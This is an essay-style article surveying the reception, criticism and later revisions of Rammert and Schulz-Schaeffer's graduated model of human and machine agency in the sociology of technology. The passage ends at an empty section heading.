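# Reception and criticism of Werner Rammert's graduated theory of agency

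## What the graduated model of agency says

The German sociologists Werner Rammert, then a professor at the Technical University of Berlin, and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer first set out the graduated model of agency in *Technik und Handeln* ("Technology and Action") in 2002. The model belongs to the sociology of technology, which studies how technical devices and social life shape each other. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer hold that action comes on three levels, with degrees within each, rather than being simply present or absent. In their view, a researcher has to find out case by case how much of the action falls to people and how much to machines. Schulz-Schaeffer and Rammert (2019) revisited the model in *Technik, Handeln und Praxis*.

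The model's German name is *gradualisierter Handlungsbegriff*, a graduated concept of action. English texts also use "gradual action". "Agency" stands for *Handlungsträgerschaft*, literally being a bearer of action. The word lets the authors ask who or what carries an action without assuming it is a person.

### Two ways of deciding the question too early

In sociology, "action" has a narrow technical meaning. In the tradition of Max Weber, it is behaviour to which the person attaches a meaning, so a greeting counts as action but a sneeze does not. By this definition, machines cannot act. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer summarise this view as "Humans act, machines merely function" and dispute both halves. They argue that people spend much of their time functioning, through habit, unconscious drives and fixed routines, and that some devices have begun to do more than function. Their examples,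 which date from around 2000, are service robots that steer around obstacles and look for a charging station when the battery runs low, software that searches databases and books the cheapest trip, and a car brake whose computer checks speed, weight and friction before converting pressure on the pedal into its own command.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's main complaint is about method. Defining action as something only conscious humans can do settles whether machines act before anyone has investigated. Harry Collins and Martin Kusch, for instance, concluded that machines can imitate only those human actions that people carry out in the same way every time. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer find this result neither surprising nor very informative, since Collins and Kusch started from the premise that "Machines can merely behave".

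Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer make the same criticism, in reverse, of actor-network theory, the approach of Bruno Latour and Michel Callon, which describes people and things in the same terms as actors. Latour works out what a device does by imagining what others would have to do without it. Without an automatic door closer, for example, somebody would have to shut the door. He argues that if the doorkeeper's work counts as action, the door closer's work should too. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer accept that both bring about a change, but in their view nothing follows from this about planning, weighing alternatives or pursuing a purpose, so actor-network theory has no terms for the difference between a door closer and an interactive computer program. They also suspect that in several of Callon and Latour's case studies the agency of things comes from the vocabulary rather than from observation.

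Rammert's tone towards the approach later became friendlier. In *Technografie trifft Theorie*, Rammert (2007) treats it as more a method than a theory and says critics often wrongly accuse it of denying the differences between people and things. This defence does not refute the complaint about the missing distinctions.

### Who flies the tourists to Tenerife?

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer start from a stream of activity already under way and ask how people pick out single actions from it and credit them to somebody, whereas theories of action usually start from a person who decides to do something. They take this approach from the social theorist Steve Fuller, who contrasts agency found in the middle of things with agency created out of nothing.

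They illustrate it with a holiday flight to Tenerife. It is just as correct to say that the airline or the tour operator flies the tourists there as to say that the pilot does, because the action is spread over many activities besides moving the controls, such as selling tickets, renting airport slots, maintaining the aircraft and guiding it through the airspace.

Other answers are that the aircraft flies the tourists, that the jet engines fly the aircraft, and that the autopilot or the radio beam flies it during the landing. The authors concede that each statement alone makes only grammatical sense, since no engine would fly to Tenerife by itself. Within the whole field of activities, though, each device does part of the work. Action is therefore also spread over people and technical devices, and the authors use "distributed action" to mean this double spread.

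One can observe how people and technology divide the work. For example, one can establish how far a pilot can still interrupt an automated sequence, and how far the software can correct a pilot's mistake. Investigators already do this with flight recorders after accidents, as do courts in suits for damages, and they distribute responsibility much more finely than the usual choice between human error and technical failure. In the English-language paper *Where the action is*, Rammert (2008) returns to the flight with a longer list of candidates for agency, from the co-pilot to the reservation software, and concludes that the proper unit of action is the whole mixed ensemble of people, machines and programs.

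Still, a jet engine and an autopilot contribute in different ways. The model's levels show how they differ, which a list of contributors cannot do.

### Three levels, with degrees inside each

The levels build on one another, each adding a criterion to the one below.

| Level | Criterion | Low degree | High degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effecting change | The behaviour makes a difference to a state of affairs | A brief disturbance | A lasting reorganisation of what people do |
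| Being able to act otherwise | The actor has alternatives | Choosing among a few preset options | Generating one's own options |
| Intentional level | Words such as "wants", "believes" and "intends" serve to steer and/or interpret the behaviour | Ascribing simple dispositions | Steering and coordinating behaviour through a complex intentional vocabulary |

The model distinguishes levels of agency and degrees within each level. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer develop the levels at some length but offer the degrees only as a sketch that needs further work.

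The model also includes a rule for choosing the level. When people treat one another's behaviour as action simply because of its effects, a researcher should not hold a machine to a higher standard, but if they expect each other to have alternatives or intentions, the machine has to meet that expectation too.

For example, a bank clerk and a cash machine both effect change when they count out banknotes and hand them over. The execution is the same, and most customers neither see nor care which parts of a payment a person handled and which a computer did.

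The difference between a clerk and a cash machine appears when a customer departs from the routine, for example by deciding at the last moment to take out less, and only in small notes. People expect a clerk to be able to respond to that, but the cash machine of 2002 carries on with its program and, in this respect, lacks the clerk's ability to act otherwise. The boundary is not fixed, however. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer mention machines that accept several currencies and cope with a change of mind, and by 2008 Rammert describes cash machines that check the customer's identity and credit line, vary the number of notes and stop when they detect misuse. Such a machine chooses among options that somebody else has set, which puts it near the low end of the middle level. At the high end Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer place people who work out their own alternatives and, more surprisingly, learning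 software agents, evolutionary algorithms and neural networks.

Anyone or anything that can act otherwise is also harder for others to predict. The authors note that players of the shooting game Counter-Strike could already hardly tell whether a program or another person controlled an opponent. One cannot simply give orders to a device that can act otherwise and wait for it to carry them out.

Illustrating the intentional level requires a different machine at the bank counter, such as a belief-desire-intention agent, a type of program known from artificial intelligence research of the 1990s. The 2002 text describes these agents but does not place one in the bank. Programmers sort the agent's stored data into categories such as beliefs, goals and commitments, which determine how the program handles each entry. It keeps a goal until it has reached it or found it unreachable, and a commitment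 until it has fulfilled it or the other party releases it. At the counter, the agent would hold a belief about the account balance and a commitment to pay out a certain sum, and it would drop the commitment if the customer withdrew the request. It could also report these states to other programs or to the customer and take theirs into account.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer contrast belief-desire-intention agents with a chess program. Strictly speaking, the program has no will to win, though an observer can interpret its moves as if it had one. In a belief-desire-intention agent, the intentional terms also define the meaning of the algorithms that run it. In his own paper from the same year, *Technik als verteilte Aktion*, Rammert (2002) puts these agents on the highest level for this reason, while service robots that plan their own route stay on the middle one.

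### What "and/or" lets in

The authors place behaviour at the top, intentional level when an intentional vocabulary is used "bei der Steuerung und/oder Deutung", in steering and/or interpreting it. A person who acts on a plan and explains it afterwards meets both conditions. A belief-desire-intention agent working unobserved meets the first. The chess program meets only the second, if others make sense of what it does by saying that it wants to win, but the "or" makes that enough. Rammert's 2008 English version has "control or interpretation", without the "and".

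This is a very low bar, and even a thermostat may meet it. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in 1979 that it is consistent to say a thermostat believes the room is too cold. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer side with those who find such talk pointless where a simple mechanical description is available, but this does not exclude the thermostat from their definition. A thermostat effects change and switches between two settings, and they count the if-else branching of ordinary software as a low degree of being able to act otherwise. If people around a thermostat really did explain its behaviour through beliefs, the definition would seem to include it, at the bottom of the intentional level.

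Degrees within the intentional level soften this result. Behaviour ranks higher the more intentional vocabulary steers it, and lower the more its intention rests on what others attribute. The authors remark that in a criminal trial, a finding of intent may be better evidence of agency in those who attribute the intent than in the accused.

The criterion deliberately leaves out consciousness. Differences in mental capacity between people and machines matter only insofar as they change how people use intentional words. The authors defend this by arguing that human action also rests on attribution.

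### A debt to Giddens, against his purpose

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer adapted the three levels from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens. In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), Giddens wrote that to act is to be able to make a difference to a course of events, that an actor could at any point have acted differently, and that actors can usually explain what they do if asked. He treats these as aspects of one concept of action. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer separate them into ascending levels and acknowledge that this reading goes against Giddens's intention.

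They give their reason in a footnote. Giddens denies that action must always be intentional, but he runs into difficulties on this question. They argue that these difficulties disappear if one assumes that not every aspect matters in every situation where behaviour takes effect as action. Rammert leaves this admission out of his 2008 English paper, where he writes as if Giddens himself had distinguished three levels.

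The graduated model also changes Giddens's last criterion, which requires actors to be able to explain what they do. In the model, the criterion concerns the words used to describe the action, which may be someone else's. A chess program cannot explain its move, so it fails Giddens's test, but it can still reach the intentional level.

### Rammert's separate scale for machines

The same 2008 paper contains another scale, which ranks technical objects by five "levels of agency": passive, semi-active, re-active, pro-active and co-operative. In Rammert's example, a purely mechanical brake is passive. Adding a small motor makes it semi-active, and adding a feedback instrument makes it re-active. The brakes of high-speed trains are pro-active because they start to act by themselves after monitoring and computing critical data. If the brakes on different wheels also communicate with each other,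 the system is co-operative. Rammert adds that for the lowest two or even three levels, the vocabulary of agency yields no new insight and a mechanical description is enough.

An earlier version of the model, in Rammert's *Technik in Aktion* (2003), uses different names for the levels: passive, active, reactive, interactive and transactive. It illustrates them with a drill instead of a brake. Transactive systems, the highest level, reflect on the relation between ends and means and change it by themselves. Rammert writes that only human teams have done this so far.

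Readers can easily confuse the two schemes because later authors often cite only one of them. The machine scale grades devices by how much they do on their own, while the three-level model grades action, whoever or whatever performs it. A speed bump is at the bottom of the machine scale because it does nothing by itself, but in the three-level model it effects lasting change. The bank clerk appears only in the three-level model. A set of co-operating brakes is at the top of the machine scale, but it reaches the intentional level only if somebody steers or interprets it in terms of wanting and believing.

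The number of levels alone does not identify which scheme an author means. Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, also distinguishes five levels of agency, drawing them from Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's joint work "among others".

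## The objections that machines lack intentions and that agency has no degrees

A chess program that reaches the highest level of Rammert's graduated model has a wish to win only because people ascribe one to it. In his 2014 essay *Gehaltvolle Intentionalität* ("Contentful Intentionality"), the sociologist Peter Isenböck asks what people must already be able to do to ascribe such a wish.

### Borrowed intentions

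Isenböck builds on the philosopher Robert Brandom. He uses "intentionality" to mean having beliefs, wishes and intentions, and he distinguishes the intentionality that people confer on something from the intentionality they exercise in conferring it. He argues that the conferred kind depends on the exercised kind and in a sense derives from it. Nobody can understand what it means to ascribe a wish to a chess program without first understanding the people who ascribe it.

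In Isenböck's example, people assume that someone knows rain makes you wet and does not want to get wet. They thereby credit that person with a reason to take shelter and regard the person as bound to act on it, whatever the person then does. An observer who recorded only movements would never find this obligation. Ascribing an intention therefore means applying a norm, which requires a practice with norms and language. Following Brandom, Isenböck locates the original intentionality in a community whose members treat one another this way, mostly implicitly, and not in any single mind.

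Isenböck cites Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer once, in a passage on actor-network theory, for the view that a researcher never has to assume properties specific to human intentionality. He describes their position correctly, though citing them there is a little unfair because they wrote partly against actor-network theory. He also agrees with them that the human actor is a historical construction, but he finds no account of who does the constructing.

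Isenböck's objection is fairly narrow, because he leaves open what sort of thing people may treat as having intentions and does not require it to speak. He even holds that a human being gets this status only because others ascribe it. The chess player and the chess program are therefore alike in that others can ascribe intentions to both, but only the player can also ascribe intentions to others.

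In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), Harry Collins and Martin Kusch distinguish two kinds of human action. They call an action "mimeomorphic" if people carry it out the same way every time, so that anyone who copied the movements would reproduce it. "Polymorphic" action varies with the situation, and one has to understand its meaning to know which movements would count as carrying it out. For a bank teller, counting out notes would be mimeomorphic, while working out what a confused customer wants would be polymorphic. A machine can take over the counting because it can copy the movements.

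Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer object that Collins and Kusch assumed their conclusion. This is a fair objection to the claim that machines never act with intention. It does not affect Collins and Kusch's distinction between two kinds of human action, because one can draw that distinction without assuming anything about machines. The distinction also supports a falsifiable prediction that machines will break down wherever the right behaviour depends on the situation.

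Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer have a better argument against this prediction. They write that the choice between following an algorithm and grasping a meaning is too rigid to cover cases in between, such as software agents that draw conclusions from earlier interactions, recognise features of a situation and adjust. Chatbots have since made the prediction even harder to defend, because they word the same refusal differently for different people. A follower of Collins and Kusch could answer that the chatbot copies the products of human understanding and has no understanding of its own, but this repeats the claim that the machine borrows its intentions.

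### Human action rests on attribution too

In the 2002 text, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer give a general reply to critics who say that machines act only in an improper sense, because people merely attribute action to them. They argue that attribution constitutes human action as well, a thesis they take from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. They support it with legal history and an essay on motives by the American sociologist C. Wright Mills.

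The legal examples show that the boundary has often moved. Between the late Middle Ages and the early modern period, the law extended legal capacity from human beings to associations and companies. Under English and American criminal law, a company can also be guilty of a crime, an idea most German criminal lawyers still rejected in 2002. Until the reforms of the 1970s, German criminal law did not accept that a mental illness without a physical cause could remove guilt. The boundary also differs within German law, since a human being acquires legal capacity in civil law once birth is complete, while criminal law protects the embryo once it has implanted in the womb.

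Mills argued in 1940 that motives are words people use to interpret conduct, rather than fixed elements inside an individual. A motive is adequate if it satisfies whoever asked about the act. The accepted motives vary by period and society, and children learn them as they grow up.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer do not conclude that people can define action however they like, because some conventions of attribution are so firmly settled that people experience them as plain descriptions of what someone is like. They use themselves as an example. As scientists, they know that a reputation attached to a named author is largely a modern invention, yet nobody will persuade them that they don't really want recognition for their work. People notice that they are attributing something only when a convention is new or breaking down. On this account, when one person holds that a machine really acts and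 another that people merely treat it as acting, they differ in how settled they take the convention to be.

This argument refutes the simple objection that people have intentions whereas machines are only given them. It does not refute Isenböck's objection, because he accepts nearly all of the argument. In each of the legal examples, legislators, judges and legal scholars moved the boundary and gave companies their status. In Mills's account, the person who asks for a motive and the person who offers one are both human. The examples show that the group receiving such status can change, but they do not settle who belongs to the group that grants it.

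Women took part in the practice that Isenböck describes even during the centuries when they had no seat in parliaments or courts. Those who could not vote still made promises, gave reasons and held other people to theirs. Their exclusion therefore does not show that the granting circle has changed too, as a defender of the model could argue.

The reply also risks a regress. If attribution turns behaviour into action, and attributing is itself an action, then someone must attribute that action too. Brandom stops the regress at the community. The 2002 text has to stop it at settled convention, but a convention is also something people practise. Schulz-Schaeffer's later book *Zugeschriebene Handlungen* ("Attributed Actions") explicitly discusses this "infinite regress". In *Deutung und Delegation* (2008), he traces most everyday talk of devices as actors to patterns that people carry over from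 their dealings with one another. That comes close to conceding that the machine's status is derivative, although he is explaining how such talk arises, while Isenböck is explaining what makes it possible.

The belief-desire-intention agents in the 2002 text go a small part of the way toward ascribing intentions themselves, since they take account of the intentions that others report to them. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer put the word "understand" in quotation marks here and add that the agents manage this only in narrow, largely predefined areas. It also does not follow that anyone would feel bound by what such an agent expects of them. Now that chatbots converse, language alone no longer excludes machines from ascribing intentions, but it is less clear that people hold a chatbot to its commitments or let it hold them to theirs.

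The model partly accounts for borrowed intention, since it ranks behaviour lower within the intentional level the more the intention depends on what others attribute. Isenböck, however, holds that this dependence is not a matter of degree. The model also has no criterion for what counts as taking part in attribution. One could add a criterion and still treat the question as empirical, by asking whether a machine in a given setting holds people to commitments and whether they accept this. As it stands, the attribution reply moves the difference between people and machines from having intentions to attributing them.

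### What the other contributors to the 2002 volume argued

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer published the model in *Können Maschinen handeln?* ("Can Machines Act?"), a collection they edited. The philosopher Armin Grunwald and the sociologists Gesa Lindemann and Johannes Weiß also contributed chapters. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer cite all three in support of Luhmann's thesis that attribution constitutes action.

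According to Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, Lindemann also offers a graduated concept of action, constructed differently but with the same aim of leaving open which entities can be actors. They refer to Weiß when they consider that conventions might in time change to include the behaviour of technical devices. They cite Grunwald on robots that store new solutions and so, in a way, learn, but also for the point that producing an effect does not make a device able to plan. That point counts much more against actor-network theory than against a model with levels.

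Grunwald sounds more sceptical in a later essay, *Soziale Roboter* ("Social Robots"). He treats talk of robots that "(allegedly)" act, decide, learn and show emotions as humanising technology, and he also sees the reverse, with people modelling themselves on data-processing machines. Rammert would probably call such talk about robots evidence of a changing convention, but Grunwald's "allegedly" suggests that he thinks the talk can be wrong.

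### A licence or a quantity

If agency is a status like marriage, which a person either has or lacks, it may be a mistake to speak of degrees of agency. In *The Matrix of AI Agency*, Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024) describe agency as a "socially granted license" to issue actions, which an entity acquires and others monitor in social practices. They use this description to argue against the idea that agency is an inherent quality of a system. They ask how people tell agents from non-agents and when people begin to treat AI systems as agents, rather than what agency really is.

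In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle make a similar criticism of AI researchers, including Alan Chan and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 about the harms of algorithmic systems with "increasing agency". They cite the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who in 2001 called it unhelpful to speak of "more", "less" or even "no" agency, because "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". She thought researchers should instead study how agency is "socioculturally mediated" at a particular time and place.

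Some of the evidence for this approach comes from grammar. Speakers of some languages, such as Samoan, mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". This marking can give an anthropologist clues about whom the speakers regard as an agent, without measuring the agent. Timaite and Castelle also mention an experiment by Anicker and Flaßhoff, after which some participants described a chatbot as agent-like and others did not. An amount of agency inside the chatbot would not by itself explain their disagreement.

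The graduated model is a less obvious target than the AI literature. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer take the question of whether machines can act to mean which technologies people define and treat as taking part in action, in what contexts and under what social conditions. Anicker and colleagues ask nearly the same question. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer cite Alan Turing as a forerunner, as do Timaite and Castelle. His test replaced the question of whether a machine thinks with the question of whether people can tell its answers from a person's.

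Calling agency a licence also does not imply that it has no degrees. Licences differ in what they cover. A learner driver, for example, may drive only under supervision. Anicker and colleagues sort agents by the abilities that people attribute to them and by their relative power in social networks, and power surely comes in degrees. Ahearn's remark counts against anyone who claims to measure agency, but the graduated model's authors make no such claim. Their degrees are rankings without a unit, and they never add them up to a score.

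Two disagreements remain. One is about what sort of attribution is enough. The 2002 text describes experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who asked people to rate a computer's performance. Participants criticised the computer less when they gave the rating to that same computer than when they gave it to another one. Reeves and Nass think people do this automatically, out of social habit. This politeness hardly amounts to a licence, since nobody monitors it and the participants might well disown it if asked. The licence view is stronger on this point, because the model's criterion for the intentional level, with its "and/or", does not distinguish an interpretation people make without thinking from one they would endorse.

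The other disagreement is about the two lower levels. The model includes a speed bump because it causes lasting change, although nobody has authorized it to act. Whether a pilot can interrupt an automatic landing depends on the aircraft's controls, not on what anyone thinks of the pilot. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer can say that convention decides whether the interruption counts as an action, but it does not decide whether the switch works.

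The model covers both what a device can do and what standing people give it, and uses the single word *Handlungsträgerschaft* for both. Ahearn's warning applies if a researcher treats evidence of one as evidence of the other, for instance by listing a program's many options and concluding that it has a lot of agency. A study could keep the model's levels and avoid this problem by reporting capabilities and standing separately.

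### Who answers for the harm

Timaite and Castelle also consider the choice of words political. They argue that companies have a reason to persuade the public that their models are agents, because blame can then pass from the company to the model. They credit the sociologist Monica Casper with an earlier version of this worry. In 1994 she warned that attributing agency to non-humans, as actor-network theory does, might deflect attention from human power and accountability.

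Two moral theologians and two information systems researchers make the most detailed case for keeping the word "agent" for people. In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues criticise the philosophers of technology Luciano Floridi, Deborah Johnson and Peter-Paul Verbeek. They cite Rammert in a footnote on the term "agency" but do not examine his graduated model, so their argument is parallel to direct criticism of it.

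Their treatment of Floridi shows what worries them. Floridi calls a system an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive, and he deliberately chooses a level of description that leaves out intentions. A program that sorts job applications can meet these conditions. If its choices have morally relevant consequences, for example because it discriminates against women, Floridi counts it as a moral agent. He does not call it responsible, since responsibility requires intention, but he calls it accountable, so people may modify, disconnect or delete it.

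Deleting the program does not settle which people should answer for the damage. Fritz and colleagues count eight candidates for responsibility when a machine-learning system does harm: the system itself, its users, the managers who bought it, the organisation, the data scientists, the people who supplied the training data, the software engineers and the developers of the underlying algorithm. Most of these people have an excuse. Users may have to work with a system they do not understand, engineers cannot foresee how it will behave once it has learned, and people often supply training data without knowing it. Calling the system an agent gives people something else to blame. Fritz and colleagues therefore want separate terms for what people do and what computers do. They consider this the only way to do justice to human responsibility and to the moral weight of the computer's behaviour.

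Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer had an answer to this kind of worry in their flight example, where accident inquiries already divide responsibility finely, down to ground maintenance and air traffic control. They hope that graduated agency will allow responsibility to be divided as finely in cases that people now put down to "technical failure". They connect this with the legal scholar Gunther Teubner's work on networks, and insist that considering the agency of machines does not mean surrendering human freedom.

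The example shows that responsibility need not disappear when many people and devices share an action. But an inquiry first establishes what each part contributed, and deciding who has to answer for it is a separate step. If a faulty engine brought the aircraft down, the manufacturer or the maintenance firm pays in a suit for damages. Responsibility for the engine's part falls on people or companies, as Fritz and colleagues would wish, and the investigators did not need to call the engine an agent.

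The model has no rule for the second step. It ranks an autopilot above an engine because the autopilot has alternatives, but a court cannot use this ranking to decide whether to hold the airline or the software firm responsible. Conversely, a manager who approved a purchase years ago contributed very little to the flight but may still bear much of the responsibility.

Air accidents are also an unusually favourable case for dividing responsibility finely, because the aircraft carries a recorder. Fritz and colleagues describe American courts that use commercial software to predict whether a defendant will offend again, although the providers do not disclose how their models work. One widely used tool used 137 features of a person and predicted no better than a simple statistical model with two, age and number of previous convictions. A judge who relies on such a score can hardly divide responsibility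 for it finely if nobody outside the company can reconstruct how it was calculated. In aviation, the flight recorder and the law of damages make fine division possible, and neither depends on a graduated concept of action.

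## Defences and revisions by Schulz-Schaeffer and others

Schulz-Schaeffer argued in 2008 that people have better grounds for treating devices as bearers of action than the mere habit of talking to them. He compared a red traffic light to a police officer's raised arm, since both stop drivers. He and Rammert later revised the model, and other writers have proposed their own gradations of agency.

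### Shouting at computers and obeying traffic lights

Schulz-Schaeffer begins with people's habit of getting angry at their computers. In a 2005 online survey, nearly two thirds of respondents, most of them advanced or professional users, said they had sworn or shouted at their computer. A bar owner in Colorado shot his laptop four times because it kept crashing, then hung it on the wall like a hunting trophy. He later admitted he should not have done it, but said it had seemed appropriate at the time.

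According to Schulz-Schaeffer, people react this way because a device that fails them resembles a person who has not done what they should. They normally take this back once they notice it, and few would seriously agree that a washing machine has plans. Attributions of this kind need no basis in the device and matter only because they change what people do. He defends the awkward word *Handlungsträgerschaft* for the same reason. The sociologists Hubert Knoblauch and Bernt Schnettler saw no advantage in it over "capacity for action", but he argues that people often credit a device with an action without crediting it with the capacity for it.

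Delegation gives people a stronger reason. Somebody designed the device to run in one way rather than another, and Schulz-Schaeffer calls this "produced selectivity" (*erzeugte Selektivität*), which is also how he defines meaning. This selectivity explains why a pump that stops has malfunctioned but a river that floods has not. Max Weber held that technical processes have only the meaning people give them when they build and use them. Schulz-Schaeffer agrees but adds that part of this meaning passes into the device as its mechanism or program.

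A traffic officer at a junction makes meaningful gestures, and drivers adjust their actions to them. Traffic lights do the same job for drivers crossing the junction, and an officer takes over again when the lights fail. Collins and Kusch would say that the city has handed only the officer's movements to a machine. Schulz-Schaeffer replies that it has handed over the whole action, because people assume that the signals, like the gestures, serve to regulate traffic.

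This also partly answers Günter Ropohl, a philosopher of technology who called the question of machine agency absurd. Ropohl argued that devices cannot set their own goals and so can only take part in human action. The traffic light has no goal of its own, but people still regard the officer as acting even though the officer probably did not choose the goal either, having been sent to the junction by a superior.

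The comparison covers only part of the officer's work, since Schulz-Schaeffer expressly leaves out the power to punish drivers, which the lights do not take over. This omission matters for Isenböck's objection that machines borrow their intentions from people, because a traffic light can only display the rule and cannot hold a driver to it as an officer can.

### The model revisited

Schulz-Schaeffer and Rammert returned to the three levels in 2019. Their text appeared in English in 2023 as *Technology, Action and Practice*, in Schubert and Schulz-Schaeffer's *Berlin Keys to the Sociology of Technology*. The book is a machine translation that people revised, mainly for content, and its terms differ from those in Rammert's own English papers. For example, effecting change is translated in the book as "transformative capacity", a term Giddens used.

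The restatement illustrates the ability to act otherwise with a navigation device, a better example than the cash machine, which only chooses among options that somebody else has listed. The developers give the device data about the road network and criteria for comparing routes. The device then calculates the possible routes and selects one, which nobody needs to have thought of beforehand. The criteria still come from other people, so a device set to find the fastest way to a town will not select a slower coast road that the driver might enjoy more. The 2002 phrase "generating one's own options" does not distinguish between generating options and setting the standards for judging them.

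Schulz-Schaeffer and Rammert add a new argument about the intentional level. In 2002 they relied mostly on attribution and on programs whose data were labelled as beliefs and goals. Now they start with people, whose intentions they consider "far less individual than we are inclined to believe". People often follow established ideas of what a situation calls for, and they are unaware of some of their intentions. Someone who joins a queue intends to wait their turn, but did not invent this intention. If such patterns can exist in cultural form, as shared knowledge, Schulz-Schaeffer and Rammert see no compelling reason why similar patterns could not exist in technical form. Researchers could then look for cases in which people and devices replace each other even on the intentional level.

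The argument makes the contrast between original human purposes and mere programs less convincing. It does not fully close the gap, because where an intention comes from is a separate question from what it takes to have one. A lift that serves calls in order follows much the same rule as people in a queue, but the people object if someone pushes in, and they expect that person to see why. Isenböck could accept that nearly all intentions follow shared patterns and still deny that a lift shares them.

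Schulz-Schaeffer and Rammert also connect the model with practice theory, which starts from shared routines such as cooking or driving, and the bodies and things they require, rather than from individual decisions. This suits the model, which had always started from activity already under way. The connection also raises the question of how a technical arrangement becomes and remains part of a routine.

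Schulz-Schaeffer and Rammert argue that technology becomes an institution, which in sociology means a settled pattern of behaviour that people encounter as a given. They describe three ways this happens: the objectification of typical actions, the objectification of past history, and multiple integration. "Objectification" means giving something a form outside people's heads. The terms recall Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann's *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), in which institutions arise when people come to expect typical actions from typical actors, and every institution has a history that newcomers did not witness.

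The traffic light illustrates all three. It gives a typical action, the officer's signal, a lasting material form. The length of its green phase preserves old decisions about which road matters more, although waiting drivers know nothing of them. Because traffic law, driving lessons and insurance claims all rely on traffic lights, a town cannot easily do without them. For the graduated model, this means that a researcher who watches only the present scene will miss the part of the action that took place years earlier, when engineers and officials decided what the device would do. Schrape similarly observes that people rarely examine how a technology shapes their actions once they are used to it.

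### Dimensions in place of levels

Schulz-Schaeffer makes a bigger change to the model in *Technology and Action*, a chapter in the same volume that he wrote without Rammert. He replaces the three levels with three dimensions. The effective dimension is bringing about a change, the regulatory dimension is controlling how the activity proceeds, and the intentional dimension is setting its goal.

In his 2017 working paper, which has the same German title as the chapter, Schulz-Schaeffer deliberately starts with an unfavourable case, in which a person uses a device purely as a means to an end. The relation between person and device is as unequal as it can be, and the device does as little as possible by itself. He calls this the "hardest possible case" for the agency of technology. Any contribution a device makes here should be even easier to find where devices do more by themselves.

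A drive to the railway station illustrates the difference between levels and dimensions of agency. On the 2002 model, a researcher ranks each participant. The engine brings about change, the navigation device can also act otherwise, and the driver has intentions as well. On the dimensional model, the researcher divides a single action among the participants. The engine does most of the effective work, the driver and the navigation device share the regulation, and the driver sets the goal. If the driver ignores the device and takes a short cut from memory, the driver takes over most of the regulation. The dimensions capture this shift directly, but the levels alone do not, because the driver and the device still rank as before.

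The change also removes the older model's awkward suggestion that a device with many alternatives is partway to having intentions. A device can take over nearly all the regulation of an activity without helping to set the activity's goal.

Schulz-Schaeffer uses the dimensions to explain why people underestimate what devices contribute. People usually attribute an action to whoever set the goal, which draws attention away from other contributions. For example, they say that the driver drove to the station, even if the driver followed a navigation system's spoken directions the whole way.

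This explains well how people talk, but it does not make the custom a mistake. When somebody has to answer for an accident, there are good reasons to ask who wanted what, as Fritz and colleagues would insist. The dimensions also lack the levels' rule that a machine has to meet only the standard that people apply to one another in the same situation. A researcher can divide an action into three parts without learning which part matters to the people involved. Schulz-Schaeffer himself accepts that an analysis of actions cannot account for all of technology's social significance, because technology also works as an institution.

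### Schrape's two additional levels

Schulz-Schaeffer and Rammert say the argument about shared patterns covers the "overwhelming majority" of human intentions, which leaves some unexplained. In March 2025, Schrape based a revised model on these exceptions. He accepts that people usually follow cultural patterns, but argues that such patterns cannot fully explain actions that depart from what others expect and solve a problem by drawing on a remote area of life.

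Schrape places "cognitive transfer" at the top of his scale and splits the old middle level in two. Cognitive transfer is the ability to draw on a mixture of experiences, often in ways that are opaque even to the person doing it. Schrape borrows an image from the sociologist Georg Simmel, who saw every individual as a point where countless "social threads" cross. Schrape's examples are inventors. John Boyd Dunlop developed the air-filled bicycle tyre after years of working with rubber as a veterinarian. Bette Nesmith Graham, a secretary in the 1950s, drew on her experience as an amateur painter when she invented correction fluid for typing mistakes.

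| Schrape's level | Place in the 2002 model | Illustration from Schrape |
|---|---|---|
| Effecting change | Lowest level | A hammer |
| Selecting between courses of action | Low degree of being able to act otherwise | An employee in an ideally formal bureaucracy |
| Generating new courses of action | High degree of being able to act otherwise | A navigation system |
| Intentional action | Intentional level, with a stricter test | Chatbots, to some extent |
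| Cognitive transfer | None | Dunlop's tyre |

Schrape also sets a stricter standard for intentional action by requiring actors to be able to explain their own actions. A chess program cannot do this, but in 2002 it qualified if people interpreted its moves as if it wanted to win. The stricter standard brings the model back towards Giddens and closes much of the loophole created by "and/or".

It is less clear that cognitive transfer belongs above intentional action. Schrape supports the idea with Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner's work on "conceptual blending", in which people combine elements from different areas of experience into a new concept. Fauconnier and Turner regard this process as mostly unconscious. If they are right, someone could make such a transfer without being able to explain it, and would reach the fifth level without meeting the test for the fourth. Transfer might work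 better as a separate dimension. It also concerns where an idea came from, whereas Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer had tried to define the intentional level without relying on what goes on inside an actor.

Schrape judged that publicly known AI systems had limited abilities on his two highest levels. Chatbots might explain their actions to some extent, but only in specific kinds of interaction. Attempts to model cognitive transfer still needed much outside control and worked only in fairly narrow domains. He added that AI systems had not yet produced an epoch-making song.

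This judgement dates from early 2025 and concerns the systems then open to the public, so it does not settle what AI can do in late 2026. An AI system that solves an old mathematical problem with little human help counts against Schrape's remark about outside control, and if it also does well in fields it was not specially built for, it counts against his remark about narrow domains.

Neither achievement would show that the system had carried an idea over from a remote field, as Schrape's criterion requires. But the criterion is also hard to apply to people. Dunlop counts as an example because his biography suggests where the idea came from. An AI system has no biography, and its training data covers almost every field, so it is hard to say which fields would be remote for it.

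### Gradations from other starting points

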